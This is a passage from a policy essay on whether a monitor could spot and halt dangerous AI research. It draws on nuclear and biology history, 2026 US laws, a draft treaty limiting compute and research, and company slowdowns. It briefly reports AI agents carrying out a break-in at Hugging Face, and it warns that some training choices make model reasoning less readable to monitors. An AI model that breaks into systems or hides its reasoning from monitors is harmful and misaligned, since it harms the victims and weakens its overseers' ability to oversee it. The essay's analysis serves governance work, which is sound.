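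In late 1944, Goudsmit's team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German project, in Strasbourg. They were mostly letters and notes in which physicists discussed their difficulties, with no master plan among them. Goudsmit could tell from these that the Germans had not yet achieved a chain reaction and were nowhere near a bomb. Some officers suspected a trick, so the mission kept looking, and in April 1945 it found the last German experimental reactor, which had never worked, in a cellar in Haigerloch.

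This was excellent monitoring. Goudsmit knew the people and the physics well enough to judge the whole German programme from some gossip and a few calculations. But the Manhattan Project went on, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. Goudsmit recalled telling an officer that, since Germany had no bomb, America wouldn't have to use its own, and the officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

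Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because there was no longer a German bomb to deter. Nobody else seems to have left for that reason, partly because secrecy kept most of the scientists from hearing what Goudsmit had found. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by 1944 there were other reasons to continue it. The war with Japan was still going on, some leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had spent nearly $2 billion.

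AI developers often say they have to move fast because others will. The history of Alsos is a reason to doubt that the leader would slow down if a monitor found that the others were much further behind than anyone thought. By then the leader may also have investors to repay and customers waiting.

### The inspectors who would fall behind

In 1946 an American government committee studied how the world could stop countries from secretly building atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its board of consultants, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Their report came out in March.

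Lilienthal's board concluded that it would not work to let each country develop atomic energy and send inspectors to check that nobody was making weapons. Inspectors would have to understand the technology at least as well as the people they inspected, and it was changing quickly. This kind of police work would bore the best scientists, who would rather do research. Inspectors without research of their own would gradually fall behind, and might miss a new method because they hadn't imagined it. They would also be constantly suspicious of the people they met, which would make the job even less attractive.

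The board proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Its staff would stay at the front of the field because they would be doing the work. Detection would also be simpler, because if no country were allowed to run its own uranium mine or enrichment plant, finding one would be enough to show a violation. Inspectors wouldn't have to guess its purpose.

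The board's proposal was never adopted. Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is closer to the plan that the board had dismissed, because it checks nuclear sites without owning them. It failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991, but its inspectors have usually accounted for nuclear material at declared sites.

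The board was therefore too pessimistic about inspection in general. Nuclear inspectors don't need to do frontier research because they mainly count and measure a few materials, and the physics of uranium hasn't changed since 1946. The board's argument applies much better to AI, where inspectors may need to look for a training method that didn't exist last year. This is a good reason to hire people who have recently done research. But a monitor that built frontier systems itself, as Lilienthal's authority would have run reactors, would add another competitor to the race.

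### How similar is AI?

| Case | Who could do the work | Commercial reward | Cost of entry | Clarity of the danger | Did those giving the warning control the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many biology laboratories | Small, but soon large | Low | Speculative, but testable | Largely |
| H5N1, 2011 | A few flu laboratories | Small | Moderate | A known killer; size of risk disputed | No |
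| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody yet | Small for organisms, larger for molecules | Very high | Extreme if the argument is right | Partly |
| Atomic bomb, 1944–46 | A few governments | Small beside the military value | Very high | Obvious | No |
| AI, 2026 | A few frontier developers; many small groups | Very large | Very high for big models, low for ideas | Varies by research line; often disputed | Seldom |

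These cases aren't a fair sample. People remember warnings that led to a famous meeting or a new policy, but forget the phone call that quietly ended a bad idea. They also forget ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong.

With that caution, the comparison on **number of actors** holds for research on the largest AI models. Only a few companies can train them, so a monitor could know most of the important people, as Berg and Relman did in their fields. The comparison fails for a method that a small group could develop on cheap hardware. The comparison on **cost of entry** holds and fails for the same kinds of research. Making a mirror bacterium would take many expensive steps, and sellers of mirror DNA could watch for suspicious orders. Sellers of advanced chips could do something similar for a huge training run, but not for one as cheap as Sapient's.

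**Commercial reward** is the biggest difference between the biological cases and AI. Oehm finds mirror life easier to discuss than most technologies because the useful thing and the dangerous thing are separate: "Mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous." Funders who gave up mirror bacteria lost little. An AI method that makes systems better at research may be dangerous for the same reason companies want it. The closest biological parallel is recombinant DNA after 1976, when Genentech had found a product and a way around the strictest rules.

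AI is much closer to biology in **clarity of the danger**. Experts on H5N1 disagreed by a factor of millions about a virus they could study in ferrets, so it's no surprise that experts disagree about AI systems that don't exist yet. Some AI worries can be tested easily, as biologists tested recombinant DNA and ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Others are more like mirror life, because a small version may behave safely and the full version may be too dangerous to try. A monitor should sort its worries this way early, since an easy test is usually better than another meeting of experts.

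The last comparison, **control of the work**, only partly holds. Berg's group could pause recombinant DNA research because its members and their colleagues chose their own experiments. Adamala and Glass could likewise give up mirror cells. A monitor may persuade an AI researcher to refuse a project, but the employer can give it to somebody else, or increasingly to an AI agent. Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. A monitor in AI would therefore have to persuade the people who allocate computing power as well as the scientists who understand the danger.

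## Does a warning lead to useful intervention?

A monitor that has found a dangerous line of research and judged it correctly still depends on other people to act. The mildest responses are quick and can reach research early, but researchers are free to ignore them. Compulsory responses take years to set up, and most apply only to large models.

### From a private word to a treaty

| Response | Who holds the power | Rough lead time | What it reaches |
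|---|---|---|---|
| A private word | Researchers and their managers | Days to months | A research line |
| Money for a safer alternative | Charities, public funders, developers | One to three years | A research line, if the alternative works well enough |
| A developer's own commitment | Chief executives and boards | Days to months | Usually models; sometimes all of a company's research |
| Incident and transparency law | Legislators, then state officials | About two years to set up, then days or weeks for each report | Incidents and large models |
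| Mandatory outside audit | Legislators, then auditors | Two years or more to set up, then up to a year for each audit | A developer's models and procedures |
| International limits on research | Governments, above all the American and Chinese | Probably many years | Research lines directly |

A private warning takes almost no effort, and it was enough to persuade Paul Berg to postpone his virus experiment in 1971. The monitor can ask for less than a complete halt, such as a safety test before the next increase in scale or a few months' delay in releasing the code. At a company, though, the manager who allocates computing power may reject a request that the researcher has accepted.

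Funders can pay researchers to find a safer way to get the same benefit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center. From 1994 it kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to build weapons for others. Similarly, if a new architecture made a model's reasoning unreadable, a funder could pay the architecture's inventors to develop a readable version. Developers would probably adopt it only if it performed about as well. Work on safer AI can also turn into ordinary AI research, because researchers often have to build better systems to test their ideas.

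A chief executive can act within days. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company can end a voluntary pause as quickly as it started one, and outsiders can't easily tell how much research continued during it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

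Governments can also act quickly when there is a product to withdraw. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Officials could not withdraw a training method that three laboratories were trying out in the same way.

### American law in December 2026

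California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last requirement is the closest to research monitoring, because it covers models the public has never seen.

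New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, so the embarrassment of a violation would probably deter it more than the fine.

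Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits begin only in 2028.

Outside auditors should arrive sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have few standards to audit against.

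These measures select companies by size and models by computing power, and an auditor mainly checks what a developer has promised or declared, so none of them follows a particular line of research. A monitor could still use them to get a developer's attention by suggesting that an auditor ask about a particular method. The developer would find the auditor's question harder to ignore than a telephone call from the monitor.

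New laws also take a long time. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, 22 months before it takes effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the speed of AI progress. He writes that in only four years, models went from barely producing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

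Some proposals would let governments intervene earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that the American government should be able to block the internal training and use of dangerous models as well as their release. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. These rules would cover research automation, but only once there was a model to assess, so they would not apply to a new method in a university laboratory.

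### A draft treaty that restricts research

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at MIRI, which turned to governance after its secret research had largely failed. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

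The limits on computing power would become weaker every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 after

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and anyone could then train it without asking permission. One invention can also do about two years' damage at once. The transformer alone is thought to have reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

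Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or let people build it with far less computing power;
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or otherwise evade the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would divide this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to stop. Governments also could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal unless it also advanced general abilities.

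Article IX would give every country an agency very like a research monitor, but with the power to punish people. The agency would maintain relationships with researchers working near the forbidden areas, explain the rules to them and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of who employed them and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. Far fewer are indispensable. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

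Small experiments would be the hardest to police. Around eight H100s are enough to develop many new ideas, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. America's financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, so governments know how to run such a scheme. Inspectors could also catch a new method when somebody tried to scale it up, by reviewing the code on large monitored clusters.

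HRM-Text would have been a good test of the draft. Sapient trained it for 46 hours on 16 GPUs. If these were H100s, they did at most about 2.6 × 10^21 operations by Scher and colleagues' estimate. That is below the draft's lower threshold, and California's threshold is nearly 40,000 times higher. Sixteen chips is also the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. Only Article VIII could have stopped the work, and an official would first have had to decide that a looping architecture was a step towards superintelligence, which experts disagreed about.

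Judging research in advance may be the treaty's biggest practical difficulty. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was mainly about machine translation, which looks harmless, so a careful official could have approved it. A broader ban would catch more such papers but would also stop much useful work.

Governments could also use the system against people they dislike. In his later paper on verification, Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. The draft's defence is that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a fair reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is several decades away, researchers would live under surveillance for a long time before anybody benefited.

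The treaty would also need nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. As a last resort, their draft would allow states to sabotage dangerous AI projects, including those in countries that hadn't signed, and such sabotage could start a war. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

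Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits would be great. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that America should pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations fail. A monitor that wanted a ban could not count on researchers to support it, since those interviewed by Field and his colleagues disagreed about red lines.

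### What warnings have achieved so far

By 30 July 2026, over 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and several chief scientists. The statement asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Critics called it naive about China and suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors.

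Critics also asked why the companies needed a government to stop work that they could stop themselves. The usual answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a slower race, but any company that slows down alone may lose. This explains why they want a common rule, but it doesn't excuse a company from taking steps that would do little harm to its competitive position.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. The essay came days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Parekh writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had dissented two days earlier.

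Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and at the end of November it announced further steps. It delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

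Forecasters expect these steps to gain very little time. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay would have a median effect of two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods and recover most of the lost time. Waiting periods do somewhat better, but Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that even a long wait has a limited effect, because researchers continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting computing power for research might achieve much more.

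| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
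| At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so they don't independently confirm one another. But in all of them, slowing research matters more than postponing a single training run. Larsen and Dean would also require companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, and would have an auditor check the figures. That would be very useful to a research monitor, even without the cap.

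The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. He is right that this gains little time, but the forecasts measure only time gained. A hundred people do about 12 years' work in six weeks, and if that work goes to alignment and security and is done well, it may be worth more than three days. The company says that no particular incident prompted the delay, so the delay can't be credited to any single warning.

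An earlier warning was much closer to what a research monitor would produce. In July 2025 about 40 researchers from rival developers, universities and nonprofits jointly warned that some training choices could make models' reasoning harder to read. OpenAI later hired and then dismissed two of the leaders, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The group asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning was and to consider this when deciding how to train them. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the UK institute had anticipated.

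That warning was early and specific, it reached the right people, and it had support inside the companies. Things might have been worse without it. But preserving readable reasoning requires sacrifices, and no developer wants to make them if its rivals don't.

### Can other researchers take over?

If a monitor's warning persuades a conscientious researcher to give up dangerous work, someone less careful may take the job, and the monitor will have made things slightly more dangerous. AI agents make this objection stronger every year.

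The best researchers may be hard to replace, so losing one in a thousand could slow progress by much more than 0.1%. The effect depends on how many other people can do the same job. If 15 of a company's 150 key researchers leave and their successors are 80% as productive, the company loses only about 2% of its output. But a new research line may depend on five people who understand it well, and if three of them leave, it could stall for a year. A private warning is therefore most useful early, before those five have published a clear explanation or trained their colleagues.

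Besides leaving, researchers can insist on a test or tell the board what they know. The signatures of over a thousand employees were awkward for the companies mainly because those who signed still worked there.

### Too early to prove, too late to stop

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become hard to change. AI has followed this pattern closely. In an essay from early 2026, Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". By September he thought AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that safety work needed time to catch up.

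A monitor can partly avoid the dilemma by asking for responses that match the evidence. When it has only a plausible argument, it can ask for a test that costs a few hundred dollars, as ARC Prize's did. A company could agree to keep a method out of its largest training runs if the test supports the argument. In that case, the monitor can also take the test result to regulators.

It also helps to decide beforehand what would count as proof. A developer might promise to tell the government if an AI system trains a useful successor without human help, and a minister might agree in advance how to respond. People can still break such promises, but they find it harder to claim that the evidence is unclear if they chose the test themselves. However, this approach works only for dangers that somebody has already described.

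### Warnings that start a race

People may hear a warning about a powerful method as advice to get it first. Flyorov's suspicions about fission led him to recommend a Soviet bomb programme, and he never suggested that anyone should stop. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy has a related problem, because leading the field gives the company more influence over safety but also speeds the field up.

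A government's response probably depends on the danger the monitor describes. A government that learns of a method for dominating its rivals has a strong reason to hurry. It has much less reason to rush towards a system that nobody can control, provided that it believes the warning. Many officials won't, and some will assume that their own engineers can control it. A monitor should therefore avoid discussing who is ahead, and should offer a way to check that rivals have slowed down too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has set similar conditions for a pause. It wants the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they have slowed.

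### A disaster may not help either

Some people expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an AI accident or attack that frightens everybody without ending in catastrophe. Posts on the online forum LessWrong have argued about whether this is likely. In one of them, researchers who favour an immediate halt list eight conditions for a warning shot that works:

- It is likely enough to happen at all.
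- It comes while people can still prevent the worst.
- It makes a strong impression.
- It happens suddenly, so that people don't get used to it.
- It surprises people enough to change their minds.
- They blame AI for it.
- They turn against further AI development instead of demanding more of it.
- Somebody has a suitable policy ready.

An engineered pandemic would frighten people, but it could easily fail the sixth and seventh conditions. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to prove that an AI system had helped design a virus. Governments might well respond by spending more on AI for medicine. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little of the fairly cheap work that would prepare them for another pandemic.

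The Hugging Face break-in worked rather better as a warning. It was sudden, and nobody doubted that AI agents had done it. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But it hurt nobody, most of the public could ignore it, and the commitments that the White House obtained two months later were voluntary.

Other contributors are more hopeful. Today's AI systems are very good at some things and bad at others, so one might attempt something alarming and fail. The evidence would probably be ambiguous, and people who had prepared could significantly affect how governments interpreted it. A research monitor would be well placed to help because it could explain which line of research had led to the incident and who else was working on it. But it would have to avoid exaggerating, since people who think a scare would be useful are tempted to find one, and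 each false alarm makes the next warning less believable.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that a research line really is heading for catastrophe. A monitor has a 50% chance of noticing it in time, a 40% chance of judging it correctly if it does, and a 20% chance of getting effective action after that. It will then prevent the catastrophe with probability

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows where improvement would help most.

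| Change | Noticing | Judging | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Ten points better at noticing | 60% | 40% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Ten points better at judging | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Ten points more chance of action | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
| Perfect noticing and judging | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Adding ten percentage points to the lowest of the three chances, which here is the chance of action, raises the overall chance the most. A monitor that spent its whole budget on analysts could not raise the overall chance above 20%. However, doubling any one of the three has the same effect, so the monitor should also consider which is easiest to double. Improving how it reads public papers may cost a few salaries, while lobbying for a new law may take years and still fail.

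The 4% is probably too high, even if all three averages are right. Suppose half of the dangerous lines are in small, open groups. The monitor notices 90% of these but gets action on only 5%, because no regulator covers them. The other half are inside frontier developers, where it notices 10% but gets action on 35%. The averages are still 50% and 20%, and the monitor still judges 40% correctly, but it now prevents

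(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.35) / 2 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

The best improvement therefore differs between the two halves. At developers, the monitor needs better access. If it noticed 50% of their dangerous lines of research instead of 10%, the total would rise to 4.4%. It already sees enough of what small groups do, but it needs somebody who can act. Raising the chance of action there from 5% to 20% would bring the total to 4.3%. Funders and university departments may be more useful allies for this than legislators.

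Finally, the monitor may spread dangerous ideas if its files leak. Suppose each file on a dangerous idea has a 1% chance of leaking, and every leak causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. If the monitor keeps one file for every line of research already heading for catastrophe, the 4% benefit falls to 3%. But a diligent monitor will also write up dangerous ideas that nobody would have pursued. With four files for every line already heading for catastrophe, the leaks do as much harm as the warnings do good, and with five it would be better to close the monitor. If only one leak in five caused a catastrophe, the harm and benefit would balance at 20 files.

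This also limits how hard the monitor should push for action. Briefing more officials might raise the chance of action from 20% to 30%, which would add two percentage points to the original 4%. If the monitor kept three such files and the wider briefings doubled the risk of a leak from each, the extra harm would be three points, more than the gain. The monitor would do better to find the one or two people who can stop the work and tell only them.
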